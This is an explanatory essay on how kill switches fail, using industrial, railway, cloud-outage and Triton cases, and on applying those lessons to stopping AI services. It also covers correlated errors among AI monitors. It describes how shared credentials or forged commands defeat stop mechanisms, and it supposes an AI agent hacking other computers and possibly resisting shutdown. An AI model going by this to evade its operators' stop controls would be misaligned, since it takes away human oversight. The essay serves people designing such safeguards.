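# How kill switches fail: single points of failure, unauthorised activation and cascading shutdowns

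## What a kill switch is and the two ways it fails

A kill switch is a mechanism that stops a system, or cuts off access to it, faster than its normal shutdown. A normal shutdown takes the parts of a system down in order and leaves them undamaged. A kill switch gives up some of that order for speed, and sometimes damages the equipment. Examples include the red button on a lathe, the cord that connects a jet ski to its rider's life jacket and cuts the engine when the rider falls off, and the command an owner uses to lock a stolen phone. Some politicians and AI developers now want kill switches for AI.

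Anyone who can operate a kill switch, and any fault that produces the same signal, can stop a system that is working properly.

### One stop from start to finish

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for the factory emergency stop, illustrates the parts of a kill switch. Suppose a worker sees a roller catch a colleague's sleeve and decides to stop the machine. That decision is the trigger, which is the human decision or automatic test that starts a stop. The stop authority is the people, keys or bodies whose command the switch obeys. On a factory floor, that is anyone close enough to hit the button, since the standard calls for a stop to take "a single human action". Pressing the button changes the state of a circuit, which serves as the control channel, the path by which a stop command reaches the system. Some component then has to act on the command, such as a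 relay that cuts the motor's supply.

Once stopped, the machine must stay stopped, whatever start commands arrive, until a person deliberately releases the button, and releasing the button must not restart it. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide to the standard, also quotes a requirement that someone inspect the machinery and find out why it stopped before anyone releases the button. A hurried crew might well skip this inspection.

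A hosted AI model is one that a company runs on its own servers and rents out over the internet. A typical kill switch for one might be used when an engineer on night duty gets an alert that an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser) is breaking into somebody else's computers. The trigger is the engineer's decision that the alert is real. Stop authority belongs to a short list of staff accounts, and a manager may also have to approve. The command goes from a web console, through the company's network, to the software that distributes work among the servers. That software stops passing requests to the model or ends the processes that run it, and customers see error messages. To restart the model, the company has to work out what the agent did, fix the cause and let traffic back in.

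Both stops have the same parts, but in the second they are spread across a network and an organisation. For *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article, Hall put the idea to several researchers, who disagreed about how hard it is. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley called the AI version "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Both can be right, because Vermeer was talking about the last two parts of the chain, the channel and the component that acts, while much of Nitzberg's worry was about the first two.

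The factory standard has a rule for those first two. ISO requires a design in which the person at the button does not have to consider the effects of pressing it. Nobody has managed that for AI. The people in charge would have to judge whether a stop is warranted, as Nitzberg pointed out, possibly before they have all the information. Vermeer added that a shutdown has competitive and operational costs, so a company has reasons to hesitate. An operator who hesitates for an hour has, for that hour, a switch that does not work. (Whether an AI would itself resist being shut down is a separate question.)

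### What "off" can mean for an AI

An AI service can be fully or partly shut off in several ways. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the kill switch US legislators have in mind as disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. Their bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. In practice, an operator has at least six options.

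| Kind of stop | What the operator does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limits how many requests a user or a model can make, or how fast | The service, more slowly |
| Suspending an account | Blocks one customer | The model, for everybody else |
| Revoking an agent's credentials | Cancels the passwords and keys with which the agent logs in to other systems | The model, which still produces output but can no longer log in |
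| Stopping inference | Ends the computation that produces the model's output | Programs that the agent has already started on other machines |
| Cutting power or network | Disconnects the servers | Copies of the model elsewhere |
| Disabling a chip | Locks the processor so that it no longer computes | Chips without the feature |

Kill switches differ mostly in scope, the set of users, agents, models or machines that one command stops. A narrow stop can miss part of the problem, since suspending one account does little if the same person has opened ten. A wide stop affects bystanders, because the servers that run a misbehaving agent are usually running other people's work too. The factory standard, as quoted by IDEC, defaults to a wide stop: each button should stop the whole machine, except where stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or interrupt production needlessly.

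None of the shutdown methods in the table can stop a copy that nobody can find. Vermeer told Hall that defenders can isolate a system if they know where it is running, and that doing so worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". For the last row, Nitzberg suggested making each data-centre chip stop computing unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Engineers call this message a keep-alive signal.

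### Failure on demand and false stops

*Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching material on the automatic shutdown systems of oil, gas and chemical plants, distinguishes between a shutdown system that does not perform on demand and one that performs without a demand. For a kill switch, the first is a failure on demand, where the switch does not stop the system when it should, and the second is a false stop, where it stops the system when it shouldn't.

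Both failures can be serious, though one of the main engineering standards comes close to treating only the first that way. IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, classes the faults behind a false stop as "safe" failures because the equipment ends up in its safe state. OREDA, a reliability database for the offshore industry, classes the same event as critical because production stops. Lundteigen and Rausand add that shutting down and starting up stress components, and that the restart is a dangerous phase in its own right. Sometimes the "safe" state is the hazard, as when an airbag goes off in a moving car.

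Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, and a pipeline with two shut-off valves shows why. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) uses this example without numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. The valves sit one behind the other and are normally open, so closing either one stops the flow. Suppose each valve fails to close on one command in 100, and closes by itself because of a fault once in ten years.

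- With one valve, an emergency command fails 1 time in 100, and a false stop comes every ten years.
- With two valves, the command fails only if both stick. If their faults are independent, that happens 1 time in 10,000. But a false stop now needs only one of two valves to misbehave, so it comes every five years.

In general, n independent ways to stop a system, each with failure probability p and false-stop rate r, give a failure probability of pⁿ and a false-stop rate of n × r. Each extra way to stop the system is also an extra way to stop it by mistake. The same goes for most things that make a switch easier to use: more buttons, fewer passwords, more staff with permission, no second approval. Taking the ease away moves both numbers back. If a stop needs two people, and each answers the phone at night nine times out of ten, the command fails 19% of the time instead of 10%. (A designer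 who can afford a third component can do better on both counts, by requiring any two of the three to agree, so this is a trade-off at a given level of complexity and not a law.)

False stops also cause failures on demand by changing how operators treat the switch. Suppose that a real emergency hits the pipeline once in twenty years. With two valves, its crew sees four false stops for every genuine one. Ye warns that a high rate of false stops erodes operators' trust, and that they may then bypass the safety function, temporarily or permanently, which leaves it unable to respond to a real emergency. A designer who adds ways to stop without counting the false stops can therefore end up with a system that looks much safer on paper but doesn't stop at all. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, requires designers to state a maximum rate of false stops, but Ye says that safety engineers are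 often preoccupied with the figure for failures on demand and unfamiliar with the one for false stops.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons engineers state the conflict most clearly. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* says a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. *Always/Never*, a documentary film announcement from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers much of the US arsenal, says "never" has to cover accident, equipment failure, human mistake and malicious intent. A kill switch has the same two requirements. It must always stop the system when someone with stop authority orders it, and never otherwise.

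*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter by Feaver and Geers on nuclear and cyber command, observes that many measures taken for "always" created risks for "never", and vice versa. Its main example is delegation. American planners feared that a surprise attack would kill the president or cut off his communications, leaving nobody able to give the order. So in 1957 Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons when there was no time for a presidential decision, and between his administration and Ford's up to seven senior commanders held such authority. This helped with "always", but a commander who must be able to act alone needs everything that makes an order look genuine. Feaver and Geers reason that such a commander can therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Permissive action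 links, the coded weapon locks that Sandia developed, help with "never", but they also block a commander who has lost contact with Washington and has no code.

The night engineer at the AI company is in the same position as the commander, because an engineer who can stop the model without anyone's approval can also stop it for no good reason.

The comparison is limited because the two failures are harder to rank for an AI service. A weapon that does nothing is safe, at least for the people near it, so its designers can be very strict about "never". The Department of Defense allows a one-in-a-billion chance that a weapon will detonate before the arming signals arrive, over its lifetime in normal conditions, and a one-in-a-million chance per accident. A factory emergency stop is instead designed to be easy to trigger. Its button is red on a yellow background, preferably without text, because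 a worker who has to read a label may hesitate, as IDEC explains. Until the standard was revised in 2015, many kinds of machine could not have a guard around the button, and the preferred way to prevent accidental presses is still to put the button away from busy areas. Nothing checks who is pressing it. This design is sensible when a false stop only interrupts production and a failure to stop could take off someone's hand. But when hospitals, banks and many ordinary people depend on an AI service, stopping it can do harm, as can leaving it running.

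### Accident, misuse and attack

False stops that involve people have three kinds of cause, and a defence against one may do nothing about the next.

On the evening of 29 August 2021, a dip in the mains supply disturbed equipment at the New York subway's control centre. About forty minutes later, at 9:06, all the equipment on one of the centre's power distribution units lost power. Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*, which summarises two engineering firms' reports, says somebody had pressed an emergency power-off button that lacked its protective plastic cover. The press appeared to be accidental, according to a statement by the head of the transit authority quoted in CBS News' *Officials*. Most of the damage came from the restart. Staff did not restore power to the unit until 10:30, and the control centre was not back to normal until 11:15. According to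 Newsday, the outage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains, roughly half of those running, and many of the riders climbed down onto the tracks, so crews had to search the tunnels before service could resume.

A common mistake of this kind is to press the emergency power-off button instead of the one that opens the door. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017), a presentation for people who run data centres, notes that visitors and staff sometimes do this. US government rules for cloud providers, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*, therefore call for a label and a cover on the button.

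A cover over the button would probably have prevented the New York shutdown, but one did not protect the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's electricity grid. Late on 15 April 2007, a contract employee used his own security access to enter its data centre, broke the glass over the emergency power-off button and pressed it, according to court documents cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Suspect arrested in threat to power grid* (2007). Most of the building lost power. For two hours the operators could not communicate with the electricity market, which left the grid vulnerable to shortages. The man was upset with his employer, according to UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007), and he pleaded guilty that December.

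This is misuse by someone authorised only in the sense that his badge opened the door. Nobody had given him the job of deciding when to cut the power, but anyone who could reach the button had stop authority, whatever the rules said. The Los Angeles Times' *Alleged saboteur of power grid gained access despite warning* reports that the operator had let him keep his access after a warning.

The third cause is attack, in which someone without authority triggers the switch. The attacker may forge a command, steal a key or, if the trigger is automatic, create the conditions that set it off. Lundteigen and Rausand mention fire detectors that respond to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame, and an attacker who knows a detector does this can set it off deliberately with a flame. A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can try to affect it. For the button on a lathe, that is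 little more than the floor around it. For the hosted model, it includes every staff account that can issue a stop, every laptop logged in to one of those accounts, the network in between and whatever feeds the alerts.

An attacker who captures a kill switch can cause a denial of service, which makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users. Attackers usually do this by flooding a service with traffic, which takes effort to keep up. With a kill switch they need only one command, because a good switch overrides every other function and holds the system down until somebody has inspected it and deliberately reset it. *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also counts delaying time-critical operations as denial of service. A stop command is highly time-critical, so jamming the control channel counts too, but it causes the opposite error, a failure on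 demand.

In both New York and California, the button that cut the power was a single point of failure, a component whose failure or capture defeats the whole system. The usual remedy is a spare, which here has to be a power supply that the button does not cut. A second button would have given the contractor in California another way to cut the power. The engineers who examined the New York outage recommended something close to a spare supply, with alternate circuits feeding everything in the building where feasible.

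## Single points of failure and what redundancy buys

A kill switch can be a single point of failure in two ways. A pipeline with one shut-off valve has no backup if the valve sticks. A control centre where one button cuts all the power, like those in New York and California, loses power if anybody presses it. Adding a spare helps only with the first problem. For the second, a designer can limit what the button shuts off or require a second signal before it acts.

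Safety engineers have simple formulas for what each arrangement gains and loses. The basic versions assume that the parts fail independently, but real parts often don't.

### The arithmetic of voting

Engineers call each complete path from sensor to shut-off a channel, and they name an arrangement by how many of its channels must act to cause a stop. The pipeline with two valves is a 1-out-of-2 arrangement, because either valve can stop the flow alone. A 2-out-of-2 arrangement needs both channels, and a 2-out-of-3 arrangement needs any two.

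A single channel develops faults that would prevent a stop at some rate, D per hour. These faults are hidden, because a valve that has rusted open looks like any other open valve until someone tries to close it. If the crew tests the channel every T hours, the chance that it is already broken is close to zero just after a test and rises to about DT just before the next one. An emergency can come at any point in between, so the average chance of failure on demand is DT/2. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, teaching notes from the Norwegian university NTNU, derives this result and uses it where DT is below about 0.01.

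When either of two channels is enough to trigger a stop, the stop fails only if both are broken. At time t after a test, the chance of that is about (Dt)², which averages (DT)²/3 over the test interval. This is a third higher than (DT/2)², the square of one channel's average chance of failure, because the crew tests both channels on the same day, so both are least reliable in the same weeks. NTNU shows that testing the second channel halfway through the first one's interval would cut the figure by 38% without new equipment.

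If both channels must agree, one broken channel blocks the stop, and the chance of failure rises to DT. With 2-out-of-3 voting, the stop fails when any two channels are broken. Three channels make three pairs, each with a (DT)²/3 chance that both channels are broken, so the total is (DT)².

False stops follow different formulas because staff usually notice a false signal at once. Let S be the rate at which one channel falsely signals a stop and R the number of hours a repair takes. One channel gives false stops at rate S, and a 1-out-of-2 arrangement gives them at rate 2S. A 2-out-of-2 arrangement gives a false stop only if the second channel also gives a false signal while the first is under repair. First false signals come at rate 2S, and the chance of a second during the repair is SR, so the false-stop rate is 2S²R. With 2-out-of-3, first false signals come at rate 3S and either of the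 two remaining channels can give the second, so the rate is 6S²R. Ye arrives at the same expressions.

The table uses illustrative values: D is one fault per million hours, T is a year (8,760 hours), S is one false signal per 100,000 hours, and R is eight hours.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand | Rate of false stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | DT/2, or 1 in 228 | S, or one every 11 years |
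| 1-out-of-2 | (DT)²/3, or 1 in 39,000 | 2S, or one every 5.7 years |
| 2-out-of-2 | DT, or 1 in 114 | 2S²R, or one every 71,000 years |
| 2-out-of-3 | (DT)², or 1 in 13,000 | 6S²R, or one every 24,000 years |

The value of D is realistic. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), which draws mainly on records from Norwegian oil and gas facilities, estimates the rate of hidden dangerous faults at 0.48 per million hours for pressure transmitters and 1.9 for level transmitters. The value of S is somewhat pessimistic, since the corresponding rates for faults in the safe direction are 0.58 and 4.2 per million hours.

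By these numbers, 2-out-of-3 fails on demand 57 times less often than one channel and almost eliminates false stops. But a figure of 24,000 years isn't credible for anything people build. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that uncritical analyses can produce "extremely 'good', but highly unrealistic figures". They treat the results as a basis for comparing designs, not as the true value for any one design.

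### When channels fail together

Estimates of how much redundancy helps are unrealistic mostly because they treat the channels as independent. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent components at once. If a technician misreads the manual and miscalibrates all three sensors, for example, they will all be wrong in the same way, and the 2-out-of-3 vote won't catch the error.

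The usual way to allow for this is to assume that some share of each channel's faults, written β (beta), hits every channel at once. Those faults behave as if there were only one channel, so they add β × DT/2 to the chance of failure on demand. The remaining faults stay independent and go through the voting formula as before. For 2-out-of-3 the total is

βDT/2 + ((1 − β)DT)².

With β at 5%, the first term, for shared faults, is 0.000219 and the second is 0.000069, which add up to about 1 in 3,500. The gain over one channel falls from 57 times to 15. Shared faults account for three quarters of the remaining risk, so adding more channels of the same kind would achieve little. Even if voting eliminated every other failure, the gain could not exceed 1/β, or 20 times. The same 5% cuts the time between false stops from 24,000 years to about 226. That is still much longer than the 11 years for one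 channel, but a company that owns fifty such systems could now plausibly have a false stop.

For a long time, engineers based figures like this 5% on little more than expert judgement and data from nuclear plants. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations with operating staff, who explained what had happened. Of 279 hidden dangerous faults in shutdown valves, 68 belonged to common-cause events. They proposed a β of 12% for these valves, up from 5% in the earlier handbook. For gas and fire detectors they proposed 15% instead of 7%, and for fire dampers 20% instead of 5%. The installations differed a great deal, and some had no common-cause events for certain equipment, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular plant.

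The 2-out-of-3 arrangement needs a further correction. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind these handbooks, defines β as the share of faults that disable both members of a pair. Three channels contain three pairs, and a shared fault in any of them defeats the vote. Ottermo and colleagues therefore multiply β by 2.0 for this arrangement. This reduces the 15-fold gain at a β of 5% to less than ninefold. At 15%, the gain is only about threefold, which may still be worth paying for but is far below 57-fold.

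Hauge and colleagues separate the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, which is what the components share that exposes them all to that cause. Flame detectors may share a wall exposed to sea spray, and level transmitters may share the person who calibrates them. In one of their cases, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them drew hydraulic power from one unit, which had just been overhauled and probably still had air in its lines. Although the valves looked like separate devices with a common fault, the unit was strictly speaking a shared component. A designer should count it as a single point of failure, even though it would not appear on a drawing that shows only the valves.

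### One route to every channel

The measured values of β describe accidents. An attacker looks for the coupling factor on purpose.

Suppose three channels can stop an AI service, each on its own server in its own building, but all are controlled from the same administrator account. Fires and worn-out disks will seldom disable all three. However, someone who steals the account's password can disable or trigger all three in one session. For that event β is 100%, and the vote adds no protection.

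As an illustration, with a β of 5%, faults alone cause a false stop every 11 years with one channel and every 226 years with 2-out-of-3, a twentyfold improvement. If an attacker also gets hold of the shared account once in twenty years and uses it to stop the service, the intervals fall to 7 and 18 years, and the improvement shrinks to two and a half times. Better hardware would barely lengthen the 18-year interval, because attacks now cause nearly all the false stops with 2-out-of-3.

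An attacker makes failure on demand even more likely by choosing the timing. DT/2 is the average chance that the stop fails when emergencies arrive at random moments. Someone who plans to misuse an AI agent can disable the stop before starting the emergency, and the chance that it fails is then close to one, however often the crew tested it.

O'Brien (2023), in *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks*, makes the same point about chemical plants, where risk assessments count alarms, interlocks and automatic shutdowns as independent layers although a single attack can compromise several of them. Safeguards can share software as well as a password. Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, writing about nuclear plants, note that most redundant digital designs use similar platforms or software, so one software fault can affect every channel. A flaw that an attacker can exploit in that shared software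 would also be present in every channel.

Voting regains some of its value when the routes really are separate, with different credentials, networks and administrators. Against 1-out-of-2, an attacker then needs one break-in to cause a false stop and two to block a real one. Against 2-out-of-2 it is the other way round. Against 2-out-of-3 both take two break-ins, which is a good reason to prefer it where the designer fears both errors. (Threshold control, a rule that at least t of n keyholders must approve a command, applies the same vote to people.)

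### AI models as voters

A company might use several AI models as the channels and stop an agent when most of them classify its behaviour as dangerous. Models from different developers seem at first sight to be highly independent of one another.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine models from seven developers make independent errors. Each model judged 1,000 items, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics treats k voters with average correlation φ as equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent voters. These nine models are therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent voters, and adding more models with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1/φ, or about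 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel got 72.0% right and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the panel.

Kohli's models judged whether one sentence follows from another, which is quite different from judging whether an agent is breaking into a computer, and several of them, such as GPT-4o, are old. Better models may not help much, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more often on the same wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasting, where the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82 over 568 questions, possibly because the models had learned from much the same text. A panel of AI monitors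 could therefore all miss the same dangerous behaviour, or all mistake the same harmless behaviour for an attack.

AI agents can now cheaply write several versions of a kill switch's software, but those versions may fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 human programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program and made many of the same mistakes. This time, agents using models from several developers wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed an entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 predicted if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical error, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

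Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. More than half of the single-program average comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which two sound programs would outvote. The worst group of three failed 419 times, apparently because two of its members shared the geometrical error. Voting among AI-written versions therefore seems to protect well against one bad version but poorly against a misunderstanding that several share. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared faults to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or hard to get right, which suggests that a company worried about its stop command should begin by improving the specification.

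### A kill switch that broke what it was protecting

Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025, one of its kill switches caused an outage. Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually specific account the same day.

Engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a set of tools for building web pages. To do this, they gradually rolled out an increase in the memory the network uses to inspect incoming requests, but an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then, so the engineers switched off its test rules with the company's "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems.

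The killswitch did skip the rule. But this rule was of a type that runs a further set of rules, and later code tried to read the results of that set. The code failed because the set had not run and there were no results. Affected websites then answered nearly every request with an error message. The command had reached the whole network within about a minute. The outage affected customers who account for roughly 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles, and it lasted about 25 minutes, until engineers had reversed the change.

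The faulty code had been there for many years. Staff had used the killswitch successfully several times before, following the same written procedure as this time, but never on this type of rule. Those earlier uses therefore hadn't tested the code that failed.

Safety engineers quantify this as the share of hidden faults that a test can find. In the single-channel example, suppose the yearly test finds 90% of them and the other 10% stay hidden until a complete overhaul after twenty years. By the formula in Ottermo and colleagues, the chance of failure on demand is 0.9 × DT/2 plus 0.1 × D × (20 years)/2, or about 1 in 79 instead of 1 in 228. The 10% of faults that the test misses contribute more than twice as much to that chance as the other 90%. Kill switches are especially prone to faults that stay hidden because normal operation hardly ever runs their code. A team running an AI service might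 do a weekly test of the command that suspends one customer but never test the command that stops a model while thousands of agents are halfway through their work.

Cloudflare's data centres in hundreds of cities give it a lot of redundancy against fires and power cuts, but this did not help when one command reached all of them and triggered the same bug in each. Software diversity protected some customers. The company was replacing the old software with a version in Rust, a programming language that prevents this type of error, and customers on the new version were unaffected.

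A longer outage on 18 November had followed the same course, though no kill switch was involved. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces it to a change to database permissions. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies the common factor in the two outages as the company's ability to change settings worldwide within seconds. The company already released new software in stages, with automatic checks at each stage, but had not done the same for settings. By May 2026, it had extended staged release to most settings, including the kind of control flag that caused the December outage.

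Sending a command out in stages, with a health check at each step, is awkward for a kill switch, which has to be fast. A stop command that takes an hour to spread is not much use against an agent that is breaking into somebody's computers. A short trial on a small part of the network may be a tolerable compromise. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the December command went out, so a trial of about that length would probably have exposed the bug. In some emergencies, though, even a three-minute delay would be far too long.

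Kill switches are worth keeping despite their failures. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), by a self-described "huge fan" of kill switches, argues that systems will always behave in unexpected ways, and that operators cope better when they have more controls for changing a running system. Cloudflare's kill switch had limited the damage in several earlier incidents, but such successes don't make the news.

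### A switch that depends on what it controls

According to Facebook's post-mortem (2021), the company's outage of 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance, when engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. The command unintentionally took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands and blocks dangerous ones, but a bug in the tool let this one through. The audit tool was a single point of failure of the first kind, a lone safeguard that did not work when it was needed, and the command, which alone disconnected the whole backbone, was one of the second kind.

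An automatic safety measure then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that translate its web names into numerical addresses. If one of these sites loses contact with the data centres, it stops advertising its address servers to the rest of the internet. This makes sense when the fault is in one site's own connection, because other sites can take over. But the whole backbone was down, so every site stopped advertising at once, and nobody outside could find the address servers even though they were still running.

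Engineers now had to repair the network without their usual access to the data centres, which depended on that same network. The loss of the address servers had also broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* quotes an unnamed source from an NBC report: "Everyone is just sort of standing around." Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate connection meant for such outages, was down too, and the post-mortem does not explain why. When Communications of the ACM asked for more about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add. Outsiders therefore can't tell which hidden dependency disabled the backup, but it looks like a typical common-cause failure, because two routes counted as independent went down together.

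Facebook eventually sent people to the buildings. That was slow too, because the company had designed the sites to keep intruders out and the equipment to resist tampering even by someone standing next to it. The engineers also had to restore the load carefully, because bringing everything back at once could have caused new crashes.

A kill switch for an AI service can easily have the same flaw. The engineer's console may run on the servers that a runaway agent is overloading. The login page may depend on a service that the stop command shuts down, in which case the engineer can stop the model but not restart it. If the company's engineers rely on the model to diagnose faults, they lose that help when they switch it off.

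During Cloudflare's November outage, the tool that checks whether a visitor is human stopped working. Cloudflare used that tool on its own login page, so customers who were not already logged in and had no other credentials set up could not reach the controls to change their settings. Staff had similar trouble because some internal systems were down and security checks kept them from the tools they needed for the repair.

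The remedy is a path to the switch that shares nothing with the system it stops, and someone has to check for shared parts one by one. Cloudflare's engineers audited the tools they would need in an emergency and built backup ways of logging in to 18 key services. Cloudflare says more than 200 staff practised using them in a drill in April 2026. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes. Giving more staff access makes the switch less likely to fail when it is needed, but it also gives attackers more ways in.

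Facebook made the opposite choice, accepting slower recovery from a rare outage in return for better everyday security, according to its post-mortem. That is reasonable for a social network, where a delay means more hours without service. With a kill switch, the same security measures could delay an engineer trying to reach a system that does harm for as long as it runs.

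## Forged stop commands

Facebook's engineers had to travel to the data centres because they could no longer control them remotely. A working remote stop avoids that journey, but it also adds attack surface. Only someone standing at a lathe can press its stop button, but anyone able to transmit on a radio link or network could send a stop message to a receiver there. Unless the receiver can authenticate the message, that is, check that it is genuine, any of them can trigger the stop.

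Attackers have exploited the lack of such a check on Poland's railways and in a Saudi refinery. American freight trains have had a similar weakness for at least twenty years.

### Polish trains, August 2023

Polish trains have an emergency system called radio-stop. A driver or dispatcher who sees a danger on the line sends a radio signal, and trains within range brake. The signal is the same whoever sends it, so the receivers cannot tell a genuine one from a copy.

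At about 23:30 on 25 August 2023, a false signal stopped more than 20 trains around Szczecin, in north-west Poland, and traffic resumed at about 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal* (2023) reports that the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin followed over the radio. False signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions that weekend. The following Tuesday, they stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. Sending such a signal seems to require only a simple walkie-talkie, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023).

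Police arrested two men in the eastern city of Białystok on the Sunday. One was a serving police officer, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

The railway operator said that passengers had been in no danger. Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who heads an association of Polish security officers, refused to call the episode a cyberattack. In Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, he says that the operator records several hundred misuses of radio-stop every year and has long treated them as hooliganism. If so, the forged stops of August 2023 were unusual mainly for the anthem and the attention they drew. The internal security agency still investigated. A hostile state could use the same method as bored teenagers, and could save it for a day when stopping trains would do real harm.

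Wired reported that week that Poland planned to move almost entirely to digital cellular radio, which has authentication, by 2025. Such a change is slow because a train with only the old radio cannot receive a stop command sent on the new one. Until every train has the new radio, the railway has to keep the old signal working, and anyone can still forge it.

### The end-of-train device

A long American freight train brakes by letting air out of a pipe that runs its whole length. A device on the last car reports the pressure to the locomotive by radio and, in an emergency, lets air out at the rear on command from the locomotive. In July 2025 CISA disclosed that an attacker can also send the device brake commands. The flaw, CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the radio protocol.

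CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) attributes the weakness to the protocol's use of a checksum, a number the sender calculates from the message's contents. If static garbles the message, the number no longer matches and the device can reject it. But the calculation requires no secret, so somebody who composes a false command can attach the correct checksum.

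A forged command could stop a train suddenly or, according to CISA, cause its brakes to fail. The same missing check therefore exposes the railway to both false stops and failures to stop when commanded.

Experts disagree about how serious the flaw is. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers who reported it, says that equipment costing less than $500 could disrupt the entire national railway, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the flaw would be very difficult to exploit because an attacker would need physical access to the railway. CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting it when it last updated its notice, in September 2025. Smith's $500 presumably buys one transmitter, which can reach only nearby trains, so a nationwide stop would take many people or many hidden devices. That is a serious obstacle, but perhaps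 a smaller one than Butera implied, since pranksters in Poland disrupted several regions in a few days.

The industry has long known about the problem. A researcher identified it in 2005, and Smith found it independently in 2012. In 2016 the head of security at the Association of American Railroads, the trade group that maintains the protocol, questioned the need to act, saying nobody had seen a "cyber-driven derailment" outside a test. Smith says the association later dismissed the flaw because the devices were near the end of their life, although railways still use them.

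The flaw has no quick fix. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, says the problem is in the protocol and plans no software fix. The association chose a new radio standard in April 2025. Ondas (2025), the company that led the standard's development, estimated then that more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 end-of-train devices would need upgrading, and expected the work to begin in 2026. By March 2026 the schedule had slipped, and Ondas (2026) expected complete specifications by the end of the year and the first products in 2027, 22 years after the first warning. Smith thinks full replacement could take more than five years and cost over $7 billion.

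### Triton

In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to target the safety controllers at a Saudi refinery. These small computers are separate from the ones that run the plant, and they shut it down if, for example, a pressure rises too high. In 2022 the US Department of Justice unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute. According to the department, the attackers meant to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal, so that they could damage the refinery and injure people nearby. They were trying to cause a failure on demand, but instead they caused two false stops between May and September 2017, when the malware produced a fault and the controllers shut the refinery down.

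FireEye, the security company that published the first technical account in December 2017, reported that the attackers had gained control of an engineer's workstation and used it to send the controllers new program code in the same form as the manufacturer's own software. Each controller has three processors that run one program and compare results, much like the 2-out-of-3 arrangement described earlier. The processors' copies of the new code failed a check against one another, so the controller went into its safe state. This redundancy would probably not have caught the forgery if the attackers had put identical code on all three processors.

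The malware at the refinery could also send the controllers a halt command, so the attackers could have forged a stop. As far as the published accounts show, they did not. Anyone who can reprogram a safety controller can stop the plant at will or prevent it from stopping.

The controllers already had a partial safeguard. Each has a key switch and accepts new code only when the key is in the programming position, but someone at the refinery had left it there. FireEye advised plants to turn the key back after scheduled work and to keep safety controllers off the networks that other computers use. Like the lathe's button, the key switch is a form of authentication that requires physical presence, so a remote attacker cannot turn it.

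### What a sound stop command contains

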